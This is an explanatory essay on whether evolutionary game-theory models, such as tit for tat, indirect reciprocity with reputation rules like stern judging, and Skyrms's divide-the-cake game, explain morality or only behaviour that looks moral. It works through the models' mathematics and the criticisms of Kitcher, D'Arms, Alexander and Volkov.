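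The fact that a strategy became common is not a reason to follow it. Calling the strategy "forgiveness" instead of "Rule 11" may make its spread sound more like a reason, but only because most of us already think forgiveness is good.

Neutral names would also remove the moral meaning from a description of human beings, so a critic could object that this test proves too much. If we say only that a man performed act 11 after his brother performed act 12, nobody can tell that he forgave his brother for cheating him. But we can justify the word "forgave" by adding that he believed his brother had cheated him, was angry, and decided to let it go. For a program that plays tit for tat, the five numbers describe everything that determines its moves. An animal or a person might follow the same rule because of a feeling or a belief, which we could also describe.

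### When the words help

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a reason to be less suspicious of mental words. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he argued that we can often predict what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Someone playing against a chess computer cannot follow its calculations, but can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows its queen is in danger. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in detail this way really does have beliefs and desires, and that no further inner ingredient is required.

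This defence works better for a chess computer than for tit for tat. Anyone who knows tit for tat's rule can predict every move exactly, so talk of its wishes adds nothing. Moral words can even make predictions worse. Someone who knew only that win-stay lose-shift was "nice" would probably expect it to return to cooperating after hurting an unconditional cooperator by mistake, but it keeps defecting. Also, Dennett's method attributes beliefs and desires, which are not enough for morality, since a chess computer can want to win without being kind or fair.

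The words are more useful for sorting a large number of programs. In the second tournament, all but one of the top fifteen programs were nice, meaning they were never the first to defect, and all but one of the bottom fifteen were not. The correlation between being nice and scoring well was 0.58. "Nice" is a convenient abbreviation here, and it is harmless as long as the conclusion is about programs that fit this definition.

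Words about intention can also help a player predict an opponent's moves when chance sometimes changes them. Au and Nau's *Accident or Intention* presents a method for interpreting unexpected moves in such a game. If a usually cooperative opponent defects by accident, it will probably go back to cooperating. If it defects intentionally, it may have changed its strategy, and the player should prepare for more defections. "Intended" can simply mean that the opponent's program chose the move, so the distinction is useful even if the opponent has no mind.

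Some labels are harmless because nobody takes them literally. In the Hawk-Dove game, which models animals competing for a resource, a "Dove" retreats as soon as its opponent attacks (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Readers are unlikely to conclude that this model explains pacifism. "Nice" is riskier because nice people often do avoid being the first to defect, so readers can easily overlook everything else the word means.

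Moral words can also describe a move's place in a game. Suppose two farmers could help each other with the harvest, the first helping today and the second tomorrow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we would tend to call the first farmer's help generous, or perhaps calculated, and the second farmer's help fair. Only the first has to trust the other. "Fair" may mean only that the second farmer is returning a benefit. His move alone cannot show that he helped because he cared about fairness.

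Calling a strategy "nice" or "forgiving" introduces an unargued premise when the conclusion depends on a part of the word's ordinary meaning that the definition left out. Axelrod advised national leaders not to be the first to defect. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* turns this into the principle "be nice", which sounds like advice about character. Runestone Academy's *Conclusions*, an online textbook chapter, cautiously suggests on the basis of simulated strategies that human inclinations towards "cooperation, retaliation, and forgiveness" may be partly innate. That may be true, but supporting it would require evidence that people's forgiveness works like the rule in the simulation and that they inherit it.

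"Contrition" is a more difficult case because the strategy's behaviour is closer to human contrition. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a contrite version of tit for tat that quickly restores cooperation when other players have also adapted to mistakes. If a contrite player defects by mistake, it accepts the other player's retaliation and keeps cooperating. Unlike ordinary tit for tat, the strategy distinguishes defections it provoked from those it did not. Someone who calls this a simple form of guilt has to argue that making amends is enough for guilt, without any discomfort or thought of having done wrong.

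## Whether tracking reputations is moral judgment

A tit-for-tat player responds only to what the other player has done to it. People also judge how others treat third parties, even when they have no complaint of their own. Players in models of indirect reciprocity do something that looks similar when they watch one another, label each other "good" or "bad", and help those they label good. The question is whether labelling someone this way is a simple form of moral judgment or only a way of keeping track of whom to help.

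### From Alexander to image scoring

The biologist Richard Alexander made indirect reciprocity the central idea of his book *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987). He argued that people who help others can expect something in return from third parties who saw or heard about the help, so members of a group constantly assess one another as possible partners. The mathematician Karl Sigmund (2013), in *The basis of morality*, quotes Alexander's claim that "moral systems are systems of indirect reciprocity". By a moral system, Alexander meant a society's standards of conduct, which he distinguished from morality. Sigmund then writes that moral judgments are based on assessing actions directed at other people.

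In one of Alexander's examples, A helps B, C sees this and later helps A, and A then helps C. Because A helps C in return, C may just have been looking for a reliable partner. In 1998, Sigmund and Martin Nowak showed that indirect reciprocity can work even if A never helps C in return. They considered a population so large that the same two players never meet twice. At each meeting, one player, chosen at random, is the donor and the other is the recipient. In this game, called the donation game, the donor can give up c to give the recipient a larger benefit b, or can refuse, in which case neither gains or loses anything. If both players make this choice at the same time, the game is a prisoner's dilemma with T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c.

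Nowak and Sigmund's assessment rule was image scoring. In its simplest version, observers label a donor good if he helped at his last opportunity and bad if he refused. Players called discriminators help good recipients and refuse bad ones. Suppose that a donor knows the recipient's record with probability q, and otherwise gives the recipient the benefit of the doubt. If everyone is a discriminator and nobody makes mistakes, everyone helps, so a player gains b − c from one turn as donor and one as recipient. A lone defector never pays c, but gets help only from donors who don't know its record, so it gains (1 − q)b on average. The defector does worse than the discriminators if

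b − c > (1 − q)b, or q > c/b.

If helping lowers the donor's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3, donors must know the recipient's record more than a third of the time. The condition for tit for tat is almost the same. In the donation game, the chance w of another round must be at least c/b, where c is the donor's loss and b is the recipient's gain.

### Why image scoring fails

Suppose Ben refuses to help Ann, and Carla later refuses to help Ben because of it. Under image scoring, observers label Carla bad too, since they consider only whether she helped. The next discriminator who meets Carla will refuse to help her and also get a bad label. Players who want help would therefore do better to help everyone. But if nobody refuses cheats, cheats do better than players who help, and they spread.

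Mistakes make the problem worse. Suppose a share ε of attempts to help fail, and a share h of discriminators have a good label. A donor gets a good label only by helping. Discriminators try to help only good recipients and succeed in 1 − ε of those cases, so after everyone has had a turn as donor, the share with a good label falls to (1 − ε)h. If 5 percent of attempts fail and everyone starts out good, fewer than half the players are still good after 14 turns, and the share keeps falling towards zero. Sigmund (2015), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, adds that a mixture of discriminators and unconditional cooperators can sustain cooperation for a while, but random shocks eventually let defectors take over.

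The economist Robert Sugden's remedy, proposed in 1986, was to count a refusal against the donor only if the recipient was in good standing. Carla would then keep her good label. But observers would need to know about Ben as well as Carla, and to be sure about Ben they might need to know whether Ann had deserved help.

### The leading eight

The biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa examined all assessment rules of a certain complexity to find out which can sustain cooperation. An observer can consider the donor's action, the donor's current label and the recipient's current label. Each has two possible values, which makes eight situations. A rule assigns "good" or "bad" to each situation, so there are 2⁸ = 256 assessment rules. Players also need an action rule that determines whether they help, given their own label and the recipient's. This makes four situations and 2⁴ = 16 action rules,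 for a total of 256 × 16 = 4,096 strategies.

In 2004, Ohtsuki and Iwasa reported that only eight of the assessment rules, now called the "leading eight", could sustain cooperation. If everyone uses one of these rules together with the right action rule, players with a different action rule cannot invade. Under all eight, donors count as good if they help a good recipient and bad if they refuse one, and a good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good. This settles five of the eight situations. The rules differ on how to judge a good donor who helps a bad recipient, and a bad donor who helps or refuses one. In each of these three cases, the donor can count as good or bad, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules.

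Stern judging is one of the two leading-eight rules that ignore the donor's own label. It can be written as a small table:

| | Recipient is good | Recipient is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Donor helps | Donor becomes good | Donor becomes bad |
| Donor refuses | Donor becomes bad | Donor becomes good |

The other is simple standing, which differs only in that a donor who helps a bad recipient becomes good. Suppose that Ann, Ben, Carla and Dan all start out good and that everyone sees three acts:

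| Observed act | Stern judging | Simple standing | Image scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben refuses to help Ann | Ben is bad | Ben is bad | Ben is bad |
| Carla refuses to help Ben | Carla is good | Carla is good | Carla is bad |
| Dan helps Ben | Dan is bad | Dan is good | Dan is good |

Under stern judging, Dan loses his good name by helping a cheat, and the next person can refuse to help him without losing their own. Ben can regain his good name by helping someone good or by refusing to help someone bad. Sigmund finds the second way rather odd.

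Dan might be a nurse treating an injured thief, and most of us would not think worse of him. Stern judging still does well in some models. *The complexity of human cooperation under indirect reciprocity* (Santos, Pacheco and Santos, 2021) describes simulations in which tribes with different assessment rules competed and stern judging prevailed. This is evidence that a tribe can benefit from condemning people like Dan, but it does not show that Dan did anything wrong.

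Ohtsuki and Iwasa's result is also narrow, because they tested each assessment rule only against players who acted differently but judged others by that same rule.

### When observers disagree

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone agrees about who is good. In reality, some people miss what happened or misunderstand it. Suppose that Ann thinks Ben is good, Carla thinks he is bad, and both use stern judging. If Dan helps Ben, Ann will label Dan good and Carla will label him bad. If Dan refuses, their labels will be reversed, so they will disagree about Dan whatever he does. Under simple standing, both would label Dan good if he helped, and they would disagree about him only if he refused.

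Sigmund describes simulations by Satoshi Uchida in which stern judges had slightly imperfect information. In the long run, each player's opinion of another was as likely to be good as bad and was unrelated to any other opinion, so decisions about whether to help were effectively random. Simple standing held up much better. By Sigmund's approximate calculation, the share of good opinions under simple standing settles at 1/(1 + √ε), where ε is the share of attempts to help that fail. If 1 percent of attempts fail, about 91 percent of opinions are good, compared with half under stern judging.

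Later studies included many more strategies. Perret, Krellner and Han (2021), in *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity*, tested every assessment rule of this complexity against the others when players form their own opinions. When players made no mistakes, 15 cooperative strategies were evolutionarily stable. In all 15, a good donor who helps a bad recipient stays good, so none of them uses stern judging. When players did make mistakes, only unconditional defection was stable. The test was strict because a new strategy could invade with even a tiny advantage, and Perret and colleagues note that some of the cooperative strategies might still be common where chance plays a larger part.

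In *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations*, Murase and Hilbe (2024) studied all the strategies that Ohtsuki and Iwasa had considered, again with private opinions. When all players mixed freely, average cooperation stayed below 20 percent. Some discriminating strategies could displace defectors, but unconditional cooperators then spread by chance and defectors took advantage of them. When Murase and Hilbe divided the population into many groups, almost everyone cooperated under a wide range of conditions. Players met only members of their own group and usually imitated them, but occasionally copied someone from another group. Under the most successful assessment rule, helping was always good and refusing was bad unless a good donor refused a bad recipient. Both Carla and Dan are good under this rule.

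Another way to limit disagreement is for observers to consider what the donor believed. Suppose that Dan refuses to help Ben because he thinks Ben is a cheat, while Ann thinks Ben is honest. Ann will condemn Dan if she judges by her own opinion of Ben, but not if she judges by Dan's. *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation* (Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin, 2019) models observers who take the donor's point of view with probability E, which the paper calls empathy. In simulations with 100 players, stern judging produced the most cooperation when E was high, followed by simple standing and image scoring. When E was close to zero, image scoring did best, because observers who use it ignore the recipient's reputation, so differing opinions of the recipient don't affect their judgments.

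Radzvilavicius and colleagues also let E, the level of empathy, evolve. Under stern judging, discriminators who started with enough empathy evolved a high level of it and kept cooperating, while those who started with too little lost it and defectors took over. Simple standing could not sustain empathy in the long run, because empathy lost its advantage as unconditional cooperators became more common. This eventually left the population open to defectors.

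Observers in the model show "empathy" when they judge Dan by his opinion of Ben instead of their own. The term is generous, since they feel nothing for Dan, but people do something similar when they judge each other. We often excuse someone who acted on false information. We usually also ask whether they should have known better, which the observers in this model don't do.

### What the labels have in common with moral judgments

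The labels in these models can seem moral, partly because observers label donors for acts that did not affect the observers themselves. When Ben refuses to help Ann, Carla loses nothing, yet she changes her opinion of him. A tit-for-tat player in her place would not respond.

The other is that observers who use one of the leading eight do not treat all refusals alike. Ben and Carla both refused to help someone, but only Ben lost his good label. People seem to make this distinction too. Santos and colleagues report an experiment in which players cooperated more if they could also find out about their partners' previous partners. Perret and colleagues describe another in which players often asked for this information, especially when their partner had refused to help someone. They may have wanted to know whether the refusal was justified. But Sigmund notes that many players in experiments seem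 to consider only whether a person helped, perhaps because keeping track of more is hard.

Someone can assess how a person treated others, and distinguish justified from unjustified refusals to pay, without making a moral judgment. A bank may turn down a borrower who failed to repay a different bank, but overlook a missed payment if the borrower withheld the money from a builder who never finished the job. The loan officer need not think that anyone behaved wrongly, and may only want to know whether the bank will get its money back. Similarly, a buyer may leave a bad rating on eBay to express moral disapproval, or simply to warn other buyers that parcels arrive late.

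### Swapping "good" and "bad"

In the last section, we replaced the names of strategies with neutral ones, and the mathematics didn't change. In models of reputation, we can even swap "good" and "bad", as long as we swap them everywhere, in both the assessment rule and the action rule. Under image scoring, donors who help would then become "bad" and donors who refuse would become "good". Discriminators would help "bad" recipients and refuse "good" ones. Every player would give and receive as much help as before.

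This is why Murase and Hilbe needed to study only 2,080 of the 4,096 strategies. Sixty-four strategies stay the same when the labels are exchanged. The other 4,032 form 2,016 pairs in which both strategies lead to the same behaviour, and 2,016 + 64 = 2,080. Perret and colleagues also removed such mirror images before comparing strategies.

Swapping the labels "good" and "bad" leaves the assessment table of stern judging unchanged. Under this norm, a donor who helps a good recipient becomes good, and a donor who helps a bad recipient becomes bad. Swapping the labels turns each of these rules into the other, and does the same to the two rules about refusing. We therefore can't tell from the table which label expresses approval. We can tell only from the action rule, under which players help recipients with one label and refuse those with the other.

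A defender of the models can reply that any language would pass this test. If English speakers swapped the words "good" and "bad" tomorrow and changed nothing else, they would still have the same morality. A word's meaning depends on how people use it. In the models, players help those they call "good", which is a reason to translate the label as "good" rather than "bad".

This reply is right that the swap does not show that the labels have no moral meaning, but the swap does mean that the word "good" is no evidence that they have one. We have to look at how players use the label, and they use it only to decide whom to help and how to label others. We could equally well translate it as "eligible for help". When we call someone bad, we may also blame them or think that they ought to be ashamed. Philip Kitcher thinks that a model of morality has to include a special attitude towards wrongdoers.

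### How intention entered judgments of responsibility

Suppose Dan sets out to help Ann, but his car breaks down on the way. Most of these models either don't allow such mistakes or have observers treat Dan as if he had refused. People would usually want to know what he had been trying to do. Gibson argues in *Intention-Sensitivity in the Evolution of Moral Responsibility Judgment* that our ancestors took intentions into account from the time they first held each other responsible.

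Gibson starts from four capacities that another philosopher, Marcelo Fischborn, considers essential to such judgments in modern humans: noticing that someone has broken a norm, wanting to punish the offender, assessing the offender's state of mind, and working out whether the circumstances permit punishment. Fischborn suggests the first two appeared about 400,000 years ago. He thinks the ability to tell whether others would accept a punishment followed about 200,000 years ago, when groups had become larger and a punisher risked retaliation from onlookers. On his account, people at first punished others regardless of their intentions.

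Gibson replies that sensitivity to intention was available and useful from the beginning. The evidence that it was available comes largely from chimpanzees. In one experiment, they were much less likely to get upset when a person offering them a grape accidentally dropped it than when the person pulled it away. If we share this ability with chimpanzees, our common ancestor probably had it about six million years ago, long before anyone made moral judgments.

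Gibson argues that judging people by their intentions was useful for choosing partners. Anyone who avoided a hunter because his spear had accidentally wounded a companion might lose a good partner. Another man might try to keep a whole carcass for himself and share the meat only because he couldn't defend it, and anyone who judged him by the outcome would think he was generous. In both cases, the man's intention is a better guide to how he will behave next time than the outcome is.

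Gibson acknowledges that showing an ability was available and useful may only weakly support the claim that our ancestors used it. A study of infants by the psychologist Kiley Hamlin provides some further evidence. The infants preferred a puppet that had harmed another by accident to one that had tried to cause harm and failed. But adults in some societies, including the Yasawans of Fiji and the Hadza of Tanzania, give intentions little or no weight in many moral judgments. Gibson thinks that children in these societies start out sensitive to intention and learn to judge by outcomes as they grow up. Researchers will need to study infants in these societies to find out whether this is right.

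This complicates the objection that the models leave out intention. If a Yasawan who judges by outcomes is still making a moral judgment, ignoring intention is not enough to disqualify a player in a model. Adding intention would not be enough to make the player's labels moral either. Chimpanzees can distinguish accidents from deliberate acts, but Gibson does not think they make moral judgments. Intention would also be easy to add to the models, and Perret and colleagues suggest doing so to reduce the damage done by mistakes. If observers could also see whether the donor had meant to help, there would be 16 situations instead of eight, and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 assessment rules instead of 256.

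Gibson's argument about usefulness is also more about prediction than blame. A climber may refuse to share a rope with someone clumsy, and be right about the danger, without blaming him for being clumsy. To explain moral responsibility, we also need to explain why people resent, and don't just avoid, a partner who lets go of the rope on purpose.

### Which marks of moral judgment the models have

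Philosophers do not agree on a definition of moral judgment, but several features come up repeatedly in these arguments:

| Feature of moral judgment | Do the models have it? |
|---|---|
| People judge acts that do not affect them | Yes |
| They distinguish justified from unjustified refusals | Yes with the leading eight, no with image scoring |
| They judge themselves as well as others | In some models, such as that of Murase and Hilbe, players also label themselves |
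| They consider what the person believed | Only in the model of Radzvilavicius and colleagues, and only beliefs about the recipient's reputation |
| They consider what the person intended | Not in the models described here |
| They blame wrongdoers | No, players only refuse to help |
| They expect people to answer for what they did | No |
| They can give reasons for their standards | No |

The first two are real similarities, and they make indirect reciprocity a better candidate for proto-morality than tit for tat. Players in Murase and Hilbe's simulations also label themselves, but this falls short of Korsgaard's self-government, which requires people to assess their motives. Under the most successful assessment rule in the simulations, a player who considers himself bad helps even a bad recipient, which restores his good label. He assesses only what he did, since the players have no motives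 to assess.

Blame is missing because a donor loses less by refusing to help than by helping. A donor who refuses a bad recipient avoids losing c and, under the leading eight, keeps a good label if he had one. Someone who confronts a thief, by contrast, gives up time and may put herself in danger.

Answerability means that we can ask people to explain themselves, and that their explanations can change our minds. Suppose Carla has never heard about Ben's treatment of Ann and refuses to help him because she never helps anyone. If she told us why, we would stop thinking her refusal was justified. Under stern judging, observers who know Ben's record label her good anyway. This affects the models' results. Murase and Hilbe found that players who use simple standing have trouble displacing defectors, partly because defectors get good labels by refusing to help one another. The observers cannot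 take into account that the defectors would have refused anybody.

The players cannot give reasons for their standards either. If we condemn Dan for helping Ben, he can object that even cheats deserve help when they are hurt, and he might persuade us that our standard is wrong. A player in one of these models changes its assessment rule only at random or by copying another player, usually a more successful one, and never because of an argument. People sometimes pick up moral standards in much the same way, but they can still ask whether those standards are any good.

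## Whether the models explain morality or only behaviour that looks moral

In models of reputation, players refuse to help wrongdoers but never blame them. Critics have made a similar complaint about evolutionary models of fairness. We can test this complaint with a game in which almost everyone agrees on which move is fair.

### Dividing a cake

Two people find a cake cut into ten slices. Each demands some number of slices without knowing what the other will demand. If the demands add up to ten or less, both get what they asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. This game is called divide-the-cake, and Skyrms used versions of it in the 1990s to study the origins of justice. If players can demand 3, 5 or 7 slices, you receive the following:

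| | The other demands 3 | The other demands 5 | The other demands 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| You demand 3 (meek) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| You demand 5 (fair) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| You demand 7 (greedy) | 7 | 0 | 0 |

In experiments, most people demand half. Self-interest alone does not explain why. If you expect the other player to demand seven slices, you do best by demanding three, and a player who expects you to demand three does best by demanding seven. Neither of you could then gain by changing your demand alone. The same is true if you both demand five.

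Skyrms considered a population where strategies that earn more than average spread, as in replicator dynamics. If a third of the players start with each strategy, fair players average 3.3 slices, meek players 3 and greedy players 2.3. As greedy players become rarer, demanding half becomes safer, and eventually everyone does it. But if 45 percent start out meek, 45 percent greedy and 10 percent fair, greedy players average 3.15 slices, meek players 3 and fair players 2.75. The fair players die out, and the population settles at three meek players for every four greedy ones. Everyone then averages 3 slices, because greedy players get nothing when they meet each other.

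Volkov notes that most starting populations end in equal division. The trap disappears if players meet their own type often enough. Suppose a player meets its own type with probability e and otherwise meets someone at random. In the trap, greedy players must average 3 slices to do as well as meek ones, so they must meet a meek player 3/7 of the time. A rare fair player meets meek players just as often and meets another fair player with probability e. It averages 5(e + 3/7) slices, which exceeds 3 when e is above 6/35, or about 0.17. D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998) report in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice* that, in a version with demands of a third, a half and two-thirds, almost every mixed population ends in equal division once e reaches 0.2.

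A later simulation, described in Levy's *Game Theory, Indirect Modeling and the Origins of Morality*, produced this clustering by giving players fixed neighbours. Each of 10,000 players on a grid played its eight neighbours and then copied whichever neighbour had done best. More than 99 percent of the starting populations ended in equal division, which could spread from a small cluster of fair players.

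Skyrms called results like these "perhaps, a beginning of an explanation" of the origin of our concept of justice. They show how demanding half could become common. But people with a concept of justice also judge those who demand more than half, and these results don't explain why.

### Why we resent greedy people

Suppose a greedy player appears in a population of fair ones. It demands seven slices, its partner demands five, and both get nothing. The greedy strategy soon disappears, but its partners in the model have no reason to resent it. Kitcher's *Games Social Animals Play* (1999) concludes that Skyrms may have explained why we conform to fair arrangements, but not why we have a special attitude to people who break them. A shopper may be annoyed when someone buys the last loaf before she can, but she feels wronged if someone takes it out of her basket. She goes without bread either way,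 and a concept of justice has to distinguish the two cases.

In *Models and Reality* (1999), Barrett, Eells and colleagues object that Skyrms equates our sense of justice with a set of behavioural dispositions. They also doubt that a disposition to demand half is the right one. Most people would not insist on equal shares if one of the two people sharing a cake had baked it or needed it more. In the game, nobody baked the cake and the players have identical needs. A player who believes in rewarding work, one who believes in meeting needs, and one who has never thought about justice could therefore all demand half.

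Ernst (2005), in *Robustness and Conceptual Analysis in Evolutionary Game Theory*, points out that modellers use the same few games to represent fairness, justice, cooperation and altruism, which are different things. He proposes formal conditions, based on the payoffs, for a game to be about fairness. One is that the fair outcome must be Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody could get more without someone else getting less. Ernst thinks that only an even split of the cake meets this condition, but a split of seven and three meets it too, since the meek player can gain only if the greedy one loses. Pareto efficiency therefore does not distinguish equal division from exploitation.

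### Whether guilt becomes redundant

In *When evolutionary game theory explains morality, what does it explain?*, D'Arms (2000) argues that Skyrms's model conflicts with a plausible view that morality depends on sanctions, which can include guilt as well as punishment by others. In the model, greedy players lose because they usually get less cake. If that is why people are fair, D'Arms writes in a passage quoted by Volkov, "recognition of the lost returns should suffice" and we would not need to feel guilty. But people do feel guilty, so the model seems to misrepresent what keeps them fair.

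This objection is less serious if strategies spread by inheritance. Fair players then leave more offspring whatever motivates them to demand half, and that motive might be guilt. The model explains why a disposition spread (the ultimate explanation) but leaves open what moves people to act now (the proximate explanation), so leaving guilt out of the model doesn't imply that guilt is unimportant.

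D'Arms's objection is more serious if people copy whoever gets the most cake. The players on the grid learn this way, and doing so requires only an interest in cake. Copying also gives the wrong result when greed succeeds. Someone who demands seven slices from a timid partner gets all seven and has no lost returns to recognise, yet we would expect a decent person to feel guilty.

### People who only follow rules

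The philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander built many models of this kind in *The structural evolution of morality* (2007). (He is not the biologist Richard Alexander, who wrote about indirect reciprocity.) He came to think that no such model could explain morality, because the spread of a strategy in them depends only on the payoffs from what players do. A modeller can label a strategy "punish", but the model shows only that players come to act as if they are punishing. In a passage Volkov quotes, Alexander says "we want an account of why people really punish". People who punish a cheat often want the cheat to suffer and think he deserves it.

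Volkov illustrates the objection with an imaginary world whose inhabitants behave as we do but lack our moral motives. Every morning they recite rules. One tells them to punish anyone who shares unfairly, even if doing so leaves them worse off. Another tells them to stop sharing if the people around them have stopped and are doing better. They remind themselves that these rules bring them as much success as they can expect. Volkov regards these people as expedient rather than moral. The models fit them as well as they fit us, so a model could predict our behaviour perfectly without showing that we have moral motives.

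Barrett and colleagues suggest a more realistic case, in which some people may demand half because they think, "The other player is just like me, so whatever I do, he'll do too." This confuses correlation with causation, since demanding five slices does not make the other player demand five. People who reason this way would share equally without any thought of fairness.

Alexander's objection matters most to those who think moral judgments must motivate us. Volkov notes that other philosophers think a person can judge an act wrong without being moved to avoid it. But these philosophers can still believe that moral motives exist and that a theory of how morality evolved should explain them.

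### Volkov's model of anger

Volkov replies that the critics have not specified what a model of morality would have to contain. To fill this gap, Volkov adopts epistemic emotionism, the view that moral concepts are essentially tied to emotions. Volkov treats each emotion as a function that takes a situation as input and outputs a tendency to act in a certain way. For example, unfair treatment triggers anger, which makes us more likely to confront the person responsible.

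On this view, people can have a morality without acting on it. Volkov imagines a dictatorship that forces citizens to inform on their neighbours. The citizens feel terrible guilt and want to stop, but someone who saw only their behaviour would not know that.

Volkov simulated 200 players in a prisoner's dilemma to show that a model can include such motives. The payoffs were T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1. Each player started with six neighbours on a network, and Volkov then moved some of the links at random. Unemotional players received the ordinary payoffs. Emotional players lost some payoff from distress whenever the other player defected. If they had cooperated, they might also punish the defector. Punishing lowered their own payoff but gave them satisfaction, and the more satisfying it was, the more likely they were to do it.

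Volkov reports results for two settings. In both, punishing costs 0.5 and takes 2 from the defector. In the first setting, distress takes away 1 and satisfaction adds 2. In the second, distress takes away 0.1 and satisfaction adds 1.5. When an emotional cooperator meets a defector, the payoffs are as follows:

| | Emotional cooperator, first setting | Emotional cooperator, second setting | Defector, both settings |
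|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 4 |
| Punishment | 1 − 1 + 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 − 0.1 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.9 | 4 − 2 = 2 |

A defector who escapes punishment does better than the 3 points each player gets from mutual cooperation, while a punished one does worse.

In each round, some players reconsidered their moves and tended to copy whichever move had earned more in their neighbourhood. Emotional players switched to defecting only if the gain exceeded their distress parameter (1 or 0.1). A smaller share of players could change type, from emotional to unemotional or back, depending on which type was doing better nearby. Volkov intends this change of type to represent natural selection rather than learning.

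Volkov ran 100 simulations of 10,000 rounds each. In the first setting, emotional and unemotional cooperators could coexist. In the second, emotional defectors survived alongside emotional cooperators, probably in part because emotional players would defect for a gain of more than 0.1. By Volkov's definition, the second population is completely moral even though some members defect, because they all have the emotion. The first population is not completely moral, since some of its cooperators lack the emotion.

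Volkov calls the model "woefully bad" as a serious attempt to represent anger. Real anger also warns onlookers that the angry person may punish them in future, and affects decisions in more complicated ways. Volkov did not test how much the results depend on the chosen numbers. The definition also has exceptions. We may feel nothing about a wrong we did twenty years ago, yet feel intense shame after tripping in front of someone we fancy, which is not a moral matter. Volkov aims only to show that an evolutionary model can represent at least one reasonable conception of morality.

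### Whether this answers Alexander

Volkov's model is a partial answer to the objection. In it, emotional players have a lasting tendency that influences their moves without determining them, so an angry player who does not punish is different from a player who is not angry. Earlier models of fairness could not represent this difference.

Alexander could reply that the rule-followers might copy this tendency too, by adding a rule to their morning list: "If I cooperate and someone defects against me, roll a die and punish on a five or a six." Volkov asks how we could describe someone in their world who has the anger mechanism but refrains from punishing because the prospects are poor. Alexander can easily account for this case, because an expedient person would also refrain when punishing was unlikely to benefit them.

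If the right triggers and tendencies are enough for anger, people who followed the die rule reliably enough would be angry. They would then have at least part of a morality, although Volkov says their world has none. Volkov could answer that real anger involves further tendencies that the die rule does not include. An angry person may punish a cheat on the last day of a job, when there is nothing to gain from it, and may calm down on learning that the injury was an accident. Someone who punished only for advantage would do these things only when they brought an advantage.

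Volkov expects more complex models to make the expedient interpretation less plausible. Complexity alone will not do this, since people do not attribute anger to software just because it is complex. Modellers need to include situations in which anger and expedience lead to different behaviour. Volkov's model already partly does this. Punishing reduces a player's own payoff by 0.5 and brings no immediate return except satisfaction, so an expedient player would often avoid it.

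The reply therefore moves the as-if problem from acts to emotions. This is still progress, because it is easier to say what anger does than what morality is, but the reply will not satisfy anyone who thinks anger has to be felt. Volkov accepts that a model cannot explain what emotions feel like, but argues that the real puzzle is why emotions persisted even though they often make people act against their own interests.

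The simulation does not clearly solve that puzzle either. In the first setting, an unemotional cooperator gets 1 point from a defector, while an emotional one who punishes gets 1.5. But the 1.5 includes a gain of 2 for satisfaction and a loss of 1 for distress. Without them, the punisher gets only 0.5. If players compare the full totals when they change type, as Volkov's description suggests, anger spreads partly because the model counts the pleasure of revenge as reproductive success. Volkov could avoid this by letting satisfaction and distress affect players' choices but using only the other payoffs to determine which type spreads.

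Kitcher's objection also remains. He wanted an explanation of why we treat unfairness differently from other losses. In Volkov's payoffs, emotional players suffer distress whenever the other player defects, even if they defected too, so their anger is a reaction to loss. A better model might let players become angry only if they had cooperated themselves, or if they saw someone defect against a third party.

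### Models of guilt

Other models concern what guilt makes people do. Emotion Researcher's *Guilt, Games, and Evolution* notes that people often punish others less after an apology or a display of remorse. A model in which apologising benefits the wrongdoer would therefore fit Trivers's account of guilt. Guilt would then serve a purpose even after a person has noticed that cheating did them harm. But a shopkeeper may also apologise just to keep a customer. The model can explain the apology in either case, so we need separate evidence that guilt caused it.

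Guilt that people expect to feel is easier to explain than guilt they feel afterwards, because the prospect of guilt can stop someone from cheating. Guilt felt afterwards comes too late to do that, and *An evolutionary account of guilt* notes that people prone to guilt are also more prone to depression. Ramsey and Deem propose that guilt leads a wrongdoer to send a signal that is to her own disadvantage, and that this signal makes others feel empathy for her.

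*An evolutionary account of guilt* objects that Ramsey and Deem do not distinguish guilt from shame clearly enough. This is also a problem for Volkov's approach, which identifies emotions by what triggers them and what they make people do. Someone caught stealing may look miserable because of what she did to the owner or because of what the neighbours will think. Psychologists used to say that guilt makes people repair the harm while shame makes them hide, but many researchers now doubt the early studies behind this contrast. A modeller who wants to explain guilt in particular needs a better way to distinguish it from shame.

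In a 2025 paper, Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han distinguish social from non-social guilt and study how the two evolve together in structured populations, where players interact only with certain others. Volkov cites their paper as an example of modellers' growing interest in moral psychology.

### Whether our ancestors played these games

Levy asks whether norms really spread as they do in the models, and sets aside the question of what counts as morality. In divide-the-cake models, people adopt whatever demand has brought the most cake. Real people also learn from parents and respected elders, or do what most people around them do. This could change the outcome. If everyone copied the majority, a population in which most people demanded seven slices would end with everyone demanding seven and nobody getting any cake.

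Levy also distinguishes learning more about a model from learning more about the world. Modellers who put the players on a grid found out how such players would behave with neighbours, but not whether people learn fairness by copying their most successful neighbour. Volkov's simulation has the same limitation, and Volkov leaves it to later work to compare such models with human prehistory.

Kitcher doubts that our ancestors often faced anything like divide-the-cake. Two animals that found a fruit tree were rarely equally strong, and nobody would have taken the fruit away if they both demanded too much. Other group members were often watching and could choose future partners based on what they saw. A weak animal might then do well by making small demands. It would get 30 slices if it accepted three from each of ten partners, but only 20 if it insisted on five and found four partners.

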